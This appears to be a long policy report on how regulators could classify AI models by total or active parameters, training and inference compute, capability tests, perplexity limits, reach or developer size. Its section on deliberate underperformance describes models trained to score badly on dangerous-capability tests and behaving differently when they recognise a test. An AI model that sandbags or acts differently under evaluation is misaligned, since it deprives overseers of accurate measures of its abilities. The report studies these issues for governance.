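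The same study gives the best evidence that total size measures something important. Across 41 sparse models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in factual accuracy, while active parameters explain 41%. At equal total size, sparse models are 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate on facts than dense ones. Recall also depended on total parameters in the phone-book experiment by Jelassi and colleagues.

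Stored knowledge could matter for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It is a weaker indicator of a model's ability to hack or complete long agent tasks, which depends more on reasoning and post-training.

### What the total leaves out

A model's total parameter count does not indicate how much training it received. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters both before and after it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Qwen3-235B-A22B has less than a quarter as many total parameters as Kimi K2, but Alibaba used about 60% more compute to train it, because it was trained on more than twice as much text.

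The total can also rise without a gain in ability. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that a developer can add experts with a negligible increase in operations, though they take up more memory. For example, a newly upcycled model can be several times larger than the dense model it came from and still produce the same outputs.

Copying experts raises a model's total parameter count, so it can cause false alarms but can't help a developer escape regulation. These false alarms could affect small companies. At one byte per weight, 300 billion parameters fit in the memory of four 80-gigabyte chips, so a start-up could cheaply assemble a model above the threshold. Reaching 10^25 operations costs millions of dollars, so most small developers would stay below a compute threshold set at that level.

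The more serious problem is that developers can lower the total. Heim and Koessler point out that pruning a model, which means deleting some of its weights, doesn't necessarily make it less capable. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion total parameters, so its developer could get below 300 billion by deleting just over a sixteenth of them. If those weights all came from rarely used experts, the model would still use 18 billion parameters per token. Heim and Koessler cite a 2023 paper on pruning, which doesn't establish how much capability a current sparse model would lose.

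Developers could also use the same weights more than once. Chen and colleagues' looped model does this, and it nearly matched a sparse model more than twice its size on school mathematics. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention another recent design, the hierarchical reasoning model, which has shown promising results on complex reasoning with relatively few parameters.

They also warn that compute thresholds may push developers towards designs that need fewer operations, although legislators never chose that goal. A threshold on total parameters would instead favour dense or looped models, which use more computation for each stored weight. This would give developers a regulatory reason to spend more energy on the same result.

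### Whether compute already covers size

Heim and Koessler accept that parameter count tracks capability and is simple to determine. Besides the problems with sparse models and pruning, they object that it is redundant because training compute already rises with model size. They expect developers to balance model size and the amount of training text as scaling laws recommend, so for a given architecture, compute implies the number of parameters. They describe this part of their analysis as preliminary.

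The argument works for dense models whose developers follow the recommended balance between parameters and training tokens, but many developers don't. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter.

For sparse models, the argument fails even if developers balance model size and training text perfectly. Li and colleagues, who compared dense and sparse models of equal total size, explain that the activation ratio largely determines how many operations such models need per token. A regulator who knows only the compute therefore can't work out how many idle experts a model has. Total parameters add information about sparse models, whose knowledge compute is most likely to understate.

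*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, treats parameter count as an objective and verifiable measure with many of the same strengths and weaknesses as compute. It notes that experts often consider compute the best proxy for capability, partly because it is hard to manipulate. It adds that partly redundant measures can still be useful as a backup.

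### Ranking models by each measure

The table compares five of the eleven open models, chosen to cover a wide range of sizes. Not all of their developers have published token counts, so the compute column again assumes 33 trillion tokens for each. The last column is the Progress Index score from Artificial Analysis. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Assumed compute (FLOP) | Progress Index |
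|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 (1) | 104 (1) | 2.1 × 10^25 (1) | 341 (1) |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2,400 (2) | 95 (2) | 1.9 × 10^25 (2) | 318 (5) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 (3) | 16 (4) | 3.2 × 10^24 (4) | 324 (2) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 (4) | 18 (3) | 3.6 × 10^24 (3) | 319 (4) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 (5) | 6 (5) | 1.2 × 10^24 (5) | 320 (3) |

All three measures correctly rank Kimi K3.1 Pro first but rank the other models poorly. Total parameters do slightly better because they correctly rank DeepSeek V4.1 Flash above GLM-5.3-Flash. The assumption about training text makes the compute ranking the same as the active-parameter ranking, but using real token counts would probably not make it much more accurate. For compute to rank Alibaba's two models correctly, the smaller one would need to have been trained on about sixteen times as much text as the larger one.

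The results are similar when all eleven models are included. The rank correlation with the Progress Index, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, is 0.34 for total parameters and 0.27 for active parameters. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the figures fall to 0.12 and 0.02. With so few models, none of these values is reliably different from zero. The test is also hard because all eleven are strong models with similar scores. Any of the measures would correlate more strongly with the index on a list that included weak models.

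All eleven models are sparse, so the test doesn't cover comparisons between sparse and dense models, where total parameters work poorly. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B scored one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index, although DeepSeek's model has 59 times as many total parameters. If the Qwen model is dense and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, its training compute was about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek's model used less than twice that amount.

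A lower threshold would not solve this. A law with a threshold of 100 billion total parameters would still not cover Qwen 3.8 27B, but it would cover Google's 2017 model with 131,072 experts. That model has 137 billion parameters and is far less capable than any current chatbot.

### Combining total and active parameters

Practitioners often use a rule of thumb to estimate how large a dense model would have to be to match a sparse one:

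dense-equivalent size ≈ √(total parameters × active parameters)

The geometric mean of total and active parameters is about 25 billion for Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 158 billion.

*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a variant to decide how much text to train its models on. It counts the shared parameters in full and multiplies the experts' parameters by √(k/E), where k is the number of experts that run and E is the number available. For the hypothetical model with 2 billion shared parameters and eight experts of 1 billion each, two of which run, this gives 2 + 8 × √(2/8) = 6 billion, compared with 6.3 billion under the simple rule. The paper doesn't test the square root, which it bases on the intuition that a sparse model's capacity should lie somewhere between its active and total size.

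Experiments done for other purposes provide a rough check of the rule. Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. Its loss was almost the same as that of a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, but the rule predicts only 3.9 billion. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek model with about 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, matched a dense model with 7 billion, which is close to the predicted 6.7 billion.

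The geometric-mean rule can't be right in general, because it ignores scale, training text and the kind of task. In the scaling law fitted by Clark and colleagues, the benefit of 64 experts shrinks as the model grows, but the rule gives the same multiple at every size if the ratio of total to active parameters stays the same. For factual recall, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests a dense-equivalent size close to the total, which for DeepSeek-V3 is more than four times the rule's estimate. For reasoning, the experiments by Jelassi and colleagues point to a figure much closer to the active count. The geometric mean falls between these two figures and may be a poor estimate of both.

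*The qs Inequality* (2026) proposes measuring the dense-equivalent size instead of guessing it. A developer trains a dense model and a sparse one with the same compute and compares their losses:

dense-equivalent size = size of the dense model × (dense loss / sparse loss)^(1/0.076)

The exponent 0.076 comes from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss falls very slowly as dense models grow. A sparse model whose loss is 1% lower therefore counts as 14% larger. If the rule of thumb is right about DeepSeek-V3, its loss should be about 10% lower than that of a dense model with 37 billion parameters trained on the same text. Nobody outside a large company could afford to check this at full scale, and because the formula is so steep, small differences in training quality would produce large differences in estimated size.

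A regulator could still use the geometric mean in the compute formula in place of active parameters. This would bring training text back into the measure, and it is equivalent to the earlier multiplier for sparse models with p set to 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 would rise from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and both DeepSeek-V4 models would also move above the European threshold, Maverick by only 9%. Qwen 3.8 27B would stay below it if it is dense, since its total and active counts would be the same. Using the geometric mean would thus change the legal class of seven models, but the experimental support for it is mainly two comparisons with dense models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

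## Thresholds based on inference compute

Inference compute is the number of operations used to run a trained model. A model can often do better on a hard problem by generating more tokens, either in one long chain of reasoning or in many separate attempts. This does not add to its training compute. According to *Beyond Training*, the European threshold, the revoked American one and the emerging British rules impose no duties based on inference compute.

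### How many tokens a budget buys

At 2 operations per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, needs about 74 billion operations to generate a token, and the dense Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 billion. With 8.1 × 10^15 operations, Llama can generate 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek-V3 about 109,000.

The ratio holds best when the tokens are spread over many short answers. As a single answer gets longer, attention takes up a growing share of the arithmetic. Judging by the models' published dimensions, DeepSeek-V3 could write a single answer of about 44,000 tokens on that budget and Llama one of about 9,500, a ratio of less than five.

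The saving in money is also smaller, because memory use depends on total parameters. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and Llama takes up 405. The chips also have to read weights from memory at every step. For a single user, they read only the experts that the router picks, but providers usually generate tokens for many users at once, and each token goes to its own 8 of the 256 experts. In a batch of 100 tokens with evenly spread routing, about 96% of a layer's experts run for at least one token. The chips then read nearly all 671 gigabytes, which is more than the dense model requires. The sparse model regains its advantage in much larger batches, where arithmetic limits speed more than memory reads do. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) add in *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* that communication between chips, which also slows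 training, is a significant challenge.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, made the best-known case that inference weakens training thresholds. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), he warned that more inference at deployment could "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". In the October revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote only that it could undermine such measures.

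Ord starts from an estimate by Epoch AI that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then, with 10,000 times as much inference, perform like one trained with 10^27. This thousandfold gain is within the range the estimate implies, since four tenfold increases in inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much training. But it assumes that the gains continue through all four increases, and Ord acknowledges that they often level off after a few. Better methods can delay the leveling off. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

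Someone who wants only a few answers, for example about making a chemical weapon, can use 100,000 times the usual amount of inference compute on just those answers.

Ord still doesn't recommend abandoning training thresholds. Models with more training compute also benefit from longer answers, so the most capable ones will probably still be heavily trained. One option in the revised paper is to add a second threshold of, say, 10^24 operations for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. This would cover most of the sparse models that the usual 10^26 threshold misses. All eleven of the strong open models of late 2026 would be above 10^24 if their developers had trained them on 33 trillion tokens. However, a dense reasoning model with just over 5 billion parameters would also be above 10^24 with that much data, and Ord concedes that a second threshold would make the regulatory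 line less clear.

### How far scores rise with inference

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on training thresholds. For models from every half-year studied, scores rose with more tokens and then flattened out. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

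Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but the two token counts differ only 14-fold.

The difference in operations is probably smaller still, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer active parameters. If active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they should under scaling laws, each token from the smaller model takes about a third as many operations. Fourteen times the tokens would then require only about 4.5 times the operations, and fewer for a very sparse model.

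Comparing two sparse OpenAI models released on the same day avoids some of these complications. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every reasoning-effort setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose about five times as fast with extra tokens as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. On the hardest tasks, extra inference therefore seems to be a weaker substitute for training compute, although each rate of improvement is based on only two settings.

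In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them from Google DeepMind, give examples that support Ord's view. DeepSeek-V3.2, a sparse model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters matched o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't cover repeated sampling of this kind, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

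Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model may still limit what extra inference can achieve. But they argue that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best models stay ahead.

Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 looks too large for single answers on these benchmarks. A tenfold gap, roughly the difference in training compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, is much easier to close with more inference compute. Many users would pay for fourteen times as many tokens on an important task.

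### Counting inference during training

Proposals to include inference compute in legal thresholds differ in which operations they count. Some count only the inference a developer runs to make a model, such as generating synthetic data or practice answers for reinforcement learning. The developer would measure this from its own records, and the EU already counts much of it.

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a broader count that includes the training of any teacher model but leaves out whole models that developers train and then reject. Epoch AI and its co-authors point to a harder case that current counting rules don't clearly cover, in which Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and grading rules.

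Sparsity lowers this count without necessarily making the data worse. DeepSeek-V3 can generate the same amount of text as Llama with an eleventh of the operations.

Ord thinks inference during training could matter more than inference at deployment. A developer could run a model with a lot of inference, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its final version had a playing strength of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, and the lower figure is still a professional level. Ord notes that no company had visibly made the method work for language models. The cost of trying is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running the Intelligence Index at a given score falls by a factor of about 73 each year. If the method works, the gain ends up in the weights, and a limit on inference after release would not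 cover it.

### Limits on inference per task

Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would convert unusually heavy inference into training compute. Their baseline is the inference compute of a model with the recommended balance of size and training text. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations has a baseline of 10^11 per request but uses 10^15. They value the excess at a hundredfold increase in training, so the model counts as 10^26 and crosses the European threshold. (They call the excess three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

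The baseline is a more serious problem. A model of that size uses roughly 10^11 operations to generate one token, so even a short paragraph would exceed the baseline many times over. The rule would need a standard answer length. It would also favour sparse models. A dense model with DeepSeek-V3's training compute and the recommended balance would have about 166 billion parameters and need 3.3 × 10^11 operations per token. DeepSeek-V3 could generate about 4.5 tokens for every one from the dense model before any of its compute counted as excess.

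In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi suggests a simpler approach, in which developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Auditors would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and usage logs. The records largely exist already. *Beyond Training* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter tokens for each request and count reasoning tokens separately.

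A limit on tokens would treat sparse and dense models alike, while a limit on operations would allow DeepSeek-V3 about eleven times as many tokens as Llama. To convert between the two limits, a regulator would need to know the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models rarely publish. Limits per call also do little to constrain agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of calls.

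Aguirre instead proposes a limit on speed, as part of a plan to prevent runaway superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* combines a hard cap on training compute with a cap on how fast any AI system may run, such as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. At that speed, a sparse model with 37 billion active parameters could generate about 1.4 billion tokens a second, and a dense model with 405 billion parameters about 120 million. A cap chosen for dense models would therefore be much too loose for sparse ones.

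### Total deployment compute

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies would track inference and tell regulators when a model's inference compute exceeded its training compute by some margin, unless the user was authorised or trusted.

Caputo aims to find dangerous capabilities, but total inference compute across all users is better suited to measuring how widely people use a model. Most compute may already go into deployment. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of training to inference compute of about 1 to 4.

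Sparsity distorts a fixed threshold for deployment compute but hardly affects one set relative to training.

| Tokens generated before deployment compute reaches | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 135 trillion | 12 trillion |
| The model's own training compute | 44 trillion | 47 trillion |

Training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating one. A model's total inference compute therefore exceeds its training compute once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, however sparse it is. Under a fixed threshold for inference compute, DeepSeek-V3 would need eleven times as much use as Llama before it counted as widely used.

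Neither version can distinguish a million people asking short questions from one person running an enormous search. The number of users, which EU law already lists as a criterion, measures reach more directly.

Caputo acknowledges that this monitoring would be more intrusive than counting training compute, because someone has to find out what the inference was for. Goemans and colleagues suggest inspecting a customer's records only when a spike in compute coincides with an automated warning about content. They doubt that harmful uses will always need enough inference to stand out.

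*Beyond Training* describes monitoring that works only for sparse models. A provider could log which experts run for each request and use the pattern to infer the type of work, such as programming or recalling facts. The paper describes this as feasible within two to three years, but none of the providers examined in the paper offers such logs. The logs would help against misuse only if harmful requests activated noticeably different experts from similar harmless ones.

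### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see how much inference other people use. It can recommend a maximum budget, but users can ignore the recommendation or run the model thousands of times. Caparelli Piochi would therefore require only that the documentation of open models include a disclosure. A cloud company can measure how long a customer rents its chips, but may not know which model the customer is running. Ord adds that inference, unlike a large training run, is easy to spread over many sites.

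Ord expects heavy inference to make open models somewhat less attractive, since users have to pay for it themselves. This cost would limit large-scale misuse, but not misuse that needs only a few very good answers, which sparsity makes cheaper.

Having DeepSeek-V3 make 10,000 attempts at one problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would take about 10^19 operations, including attention. Ten Nvidia H800s running at a tenth of their peak speed would finish in just under three hours, for about $56 at the rental price that DeepSeek assumed. A cloud company would have no reason to notice a job this small. The extra attempts are most useful when the user can check which one succeeded, as in mathematics and programming. Users can often do this when looking for a working attack on a piece of software.

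Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what someone could get a model to do with a given amount of time and resources. Anyone testing an open sparse model before release should assume that this person can make thousands of attempts.

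## Capability tests and developer-based triggers

A capability trigger would impose duties on a model based on its test results, regardless of how many operations or parameters it used. A developer-based trigger would depend on facts about the company, such as its revenue or research spending. Neither depends on architecture, so a regulator using either would not have to estimate k, the factor by which sparsity lowers the compute needed.

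### How a capability trigger would work

The regulator first has to choose the tests. Some measure a particular danger directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate. This is close to what a regulator wants to know, but it requires volunteers, specialists and time. Question sets such as MMLU-Pro are much easier to run, but they measure general ability, which is only indirectly related to danger.

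The next step is to set a level, which can be fixed, such as a doubling of the novices' success rate, or relative to other models, as in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. On the Intelligence Index of July 2026, the best model scored 59.9. A threshold five points below that score would have covered the sparse Kimi K3, at 57.1, but not GLM-5.2, at 51.1, while a threshold ten points below would have covered both.

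A relative level requires a common scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Epoch AI's index builds one with item response theory, a method from exam design. In its usual form, the expected score P of a model on a benchmark is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the formula to many results at once puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, even if no model has taken every test.

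The formula also shows why benchmarks become less informative as models improve. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is ten points more capable scores 73%. But a model 40 points above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and another ten points of capability add only 1.1 percentage points. Near the top of the scale, a small error in the score therefore causes a large error in the estimated capability.

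According to Understanding AI, the best MMLU score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, and the practical maximum is about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same on MMLU, although their scores still differed on harder science questions. A trigger based on capability tests has to replace such tests with harder ones, and each replacement can change which models it covers.

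Someone also has to run the capability tests. The developer has the model first and knows how to get the most out of it, but has a stake in the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This arrangement is voluntary, and a legal trigger would also need evaluators for companies that don't want them.

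Timing matters most for open models, since nobody can recall published weights. Their developers would have to test before release, and again before releasing a version with substantial further training. The rules would also have to set how many tokens a model may use per question, because longer answers raise scores.

### Deliberate underperformance and leaked questions

A developer that wants to avoid the trigger can train its model to do badly on the tests. The usual countermeasure is to let testers train the model further to see whether hidden abilities come back. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors do this kind of training. This is demanding because the testers need the weights, chips and a good idea of what they are looking for.

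The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if the developer didn't intend it to. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase as models improve.

Training data that contains the test questions has the opposite effect, making the model score too high. Under a fixed threshold, this only causes false alarms. Under a relative threshold, it can also leave other models uncovered. Suppose the rule covers every model within five points of the leader, and leaked questions raise the leader's score from 60 to 65. A model that scores 57 would no longer be covered. Private test questions reduce the problem, though a developer that runs the tests on its own computers sees them.

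### The studies for the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre's 2025 collection has six studies, including the one on compute. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* covers the Act's lower class and which models count as general-purpose. Another study proposes using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. That approach would suit sparse models that a company assembles from already trained parts, because merging them can change a model's behaviour with almost no training compute, far below the one-third criterion.

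The study of high-impact capabilities would supply a general capability score. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that adds safety benchmarks to that score. Capability benchmarks measure how much a model can do, while safety benchmarks measure how readily it does harmful things, such as answering a request for help with a weapon.

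Vanschoren proposes two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability benchmarks, along with simulated conversations that look for manipulation and signs of loss of control.
2. Models above a minimum capability level, and any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, take more expensive tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

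The first tier differs from Heim and Koessler's plan, which uses compute to decide which models to test. Their plan saves a great deal of testing, but it is a problem for sparse models because a capable one below the compute threshold would not be tested. Under Vanschoren's plan, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take the first set of tests even though its training compute is only a quarter of the European threshold.

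Testing every model with question sets looks feasible. The 809 models that Mertens and colleagues collected came from 211 base models over two and a half years, or about 85 base models a year. A regulator could afford to test several times that number this way, but it could not afford 85 laboratory trials with novices each year.

The second tier has a gap, however. Vanschoren argues that a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous, for instance by helping with cyberattacks, and that only a targeted test would reveal this. But under his scheme, such a model would fall below the capability level and be exempt from the targeted tests unless it showed warning signs in the simulated conversations or was meant for a high-risk field. Adding a few inexpensive cyber and biology questions to the first tier would narrow the gap.

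He considers the tests for cybersecurity fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. For loss of control, he points to the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. AI Luminate, a safety benchmark that mixes public and private prompts, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail more than 10% of it. The study gives no number that a regulator could adopt now, and he wants an expert group to choose the capability level. He also suggests updating the tests every six months and still considers human testers indispensable.

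### Reach as a criterion

A model with ordinary abilities can affect society if enough people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise every major model would reach nearly every internet user.

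The law already has one figure. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the EU market when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Röttger and colleagues propose a monthly count with three parts:

- registered users who send a model more than N requests through a website or app;
- internet addresses that do the same without registration;
- customers who send more than N requests through a programming interface.

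They don't specify N but expect the threshold for concern to be somewhere in the millions of users. Whoever makes the model available would report its user numbers, unless they are too small to matter, and the regulator would add them up for each model.

This works well for open sparse models, which many companies host. If three hosts have 1.2 million, 0.9 million and 0.6 million users of the same DeepSeek model, the total is 2.7 million, although no host alone reaches 2 million. The developer doesn't need to know about any of the hosts. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads and "likes" as substitutes, because neither measures how many people use a model in a given month or how many of them are in the EU.

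The count can be too low or too high. One API customer may run an app with a million users, and the regulator will miss them unless the app's owner reports too. People who use a model through several hosts are counted more than once, though the researchers expect this to make little difference. The researchers leave out individuals who run a model on their own computers, and they don't settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

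Reach is a poor substitute for a compute threshold. Röttger and colleagues focus on misinformation and on political, social and cultural bias, and say that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. A reach threshold would miss a sparse model that helped its only ten users attack a power grid. Using reach is also legally doubtful, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities". That makes it hard to justify putting a popular model with unremarkable capabilities in the upper class, even though Recital 111 treats reach as a separate ground.

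### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the loss that researchers use in scaling laws:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(correct token)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better.

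Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models on 22 November. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99, GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

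He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability. These are proposals for the industry, and no law uses perplexity.

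A limit of this kind could take effect quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the sample is small and that Toby Ord suspects the sharp change in rate is partly a measurement artefact.

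### Sparse and dense models with equal loss

A perplexity limit would treat a sparse and a dense model with equal loss identically. Tian and colleagues trained one of each, using about a seventh as much compute for the sparse model, and the final losses differed by only about 0.01. A compute threshold between the two compute totals would cover only the dense model. A perplexity limit would stop both or neither, except in the unlikely case that it fell between their final losses.

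Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it automatically reflects the gain from sparsity, along with the gains from better data and training methods. Developers can also track it during a training run, whereas most capability tests have to wait until the end. For example, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports the training loss of an open sparse model for its whole run of 18 trillion tokens, which finished in November 2026.

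Models with equal loss can still differ in ability. Sparse models tend to recall more facts than dense ones at the same loss, and adding experts can lower the loss while making mathematical performance worse. A perplexity limit would therefore be slightly too lenient on sparse models' knowledge and, where training text was limited, too strict on their reasoning. Both errors look small compared with the effect of post-training.

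### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, co-wrote the 2020 paper behind the formula 6ND. On 4 December 2026, he published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it is a poor limit by itself.

First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

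| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The gap was smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with almost the same loss.

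His second objection is that developers could game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once, but detecting subtler versions would require someone who could read the training code and data.

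Even honest developers would get figures that don't match, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. This difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that did the groundbreaking mathematics. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this part of the problem. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared test set.

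Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pre-training will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

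Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much capability progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

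Larsen and colleagues support a limit anyway. They accept that it is incomplete, and they worry that companies would save up improvements in training methods and use them for rapid growth if the limit ended. But they think some delay is worth having and that the parties could amend the standard over time. The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer when the purpose is to classify models, as it is for compute thresholds, because a regulator using loss alone would have put o3 in the same class as GPT-4o.

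### Regulating the developer

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a remark by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the American threshold of 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10^26 and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Mollick's account of the message, quoted in Willison (2025). California's law does not treat such models as frontier models, however capable they are.

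In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, with annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally, so rules for individual models miss some of it. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups.

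The main benefit of entity-based regulation for sparse models is that a covered company's duties could extend to everything it develops. A law that covered Alibaba could apply even to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is probably far below both compute thresholds.

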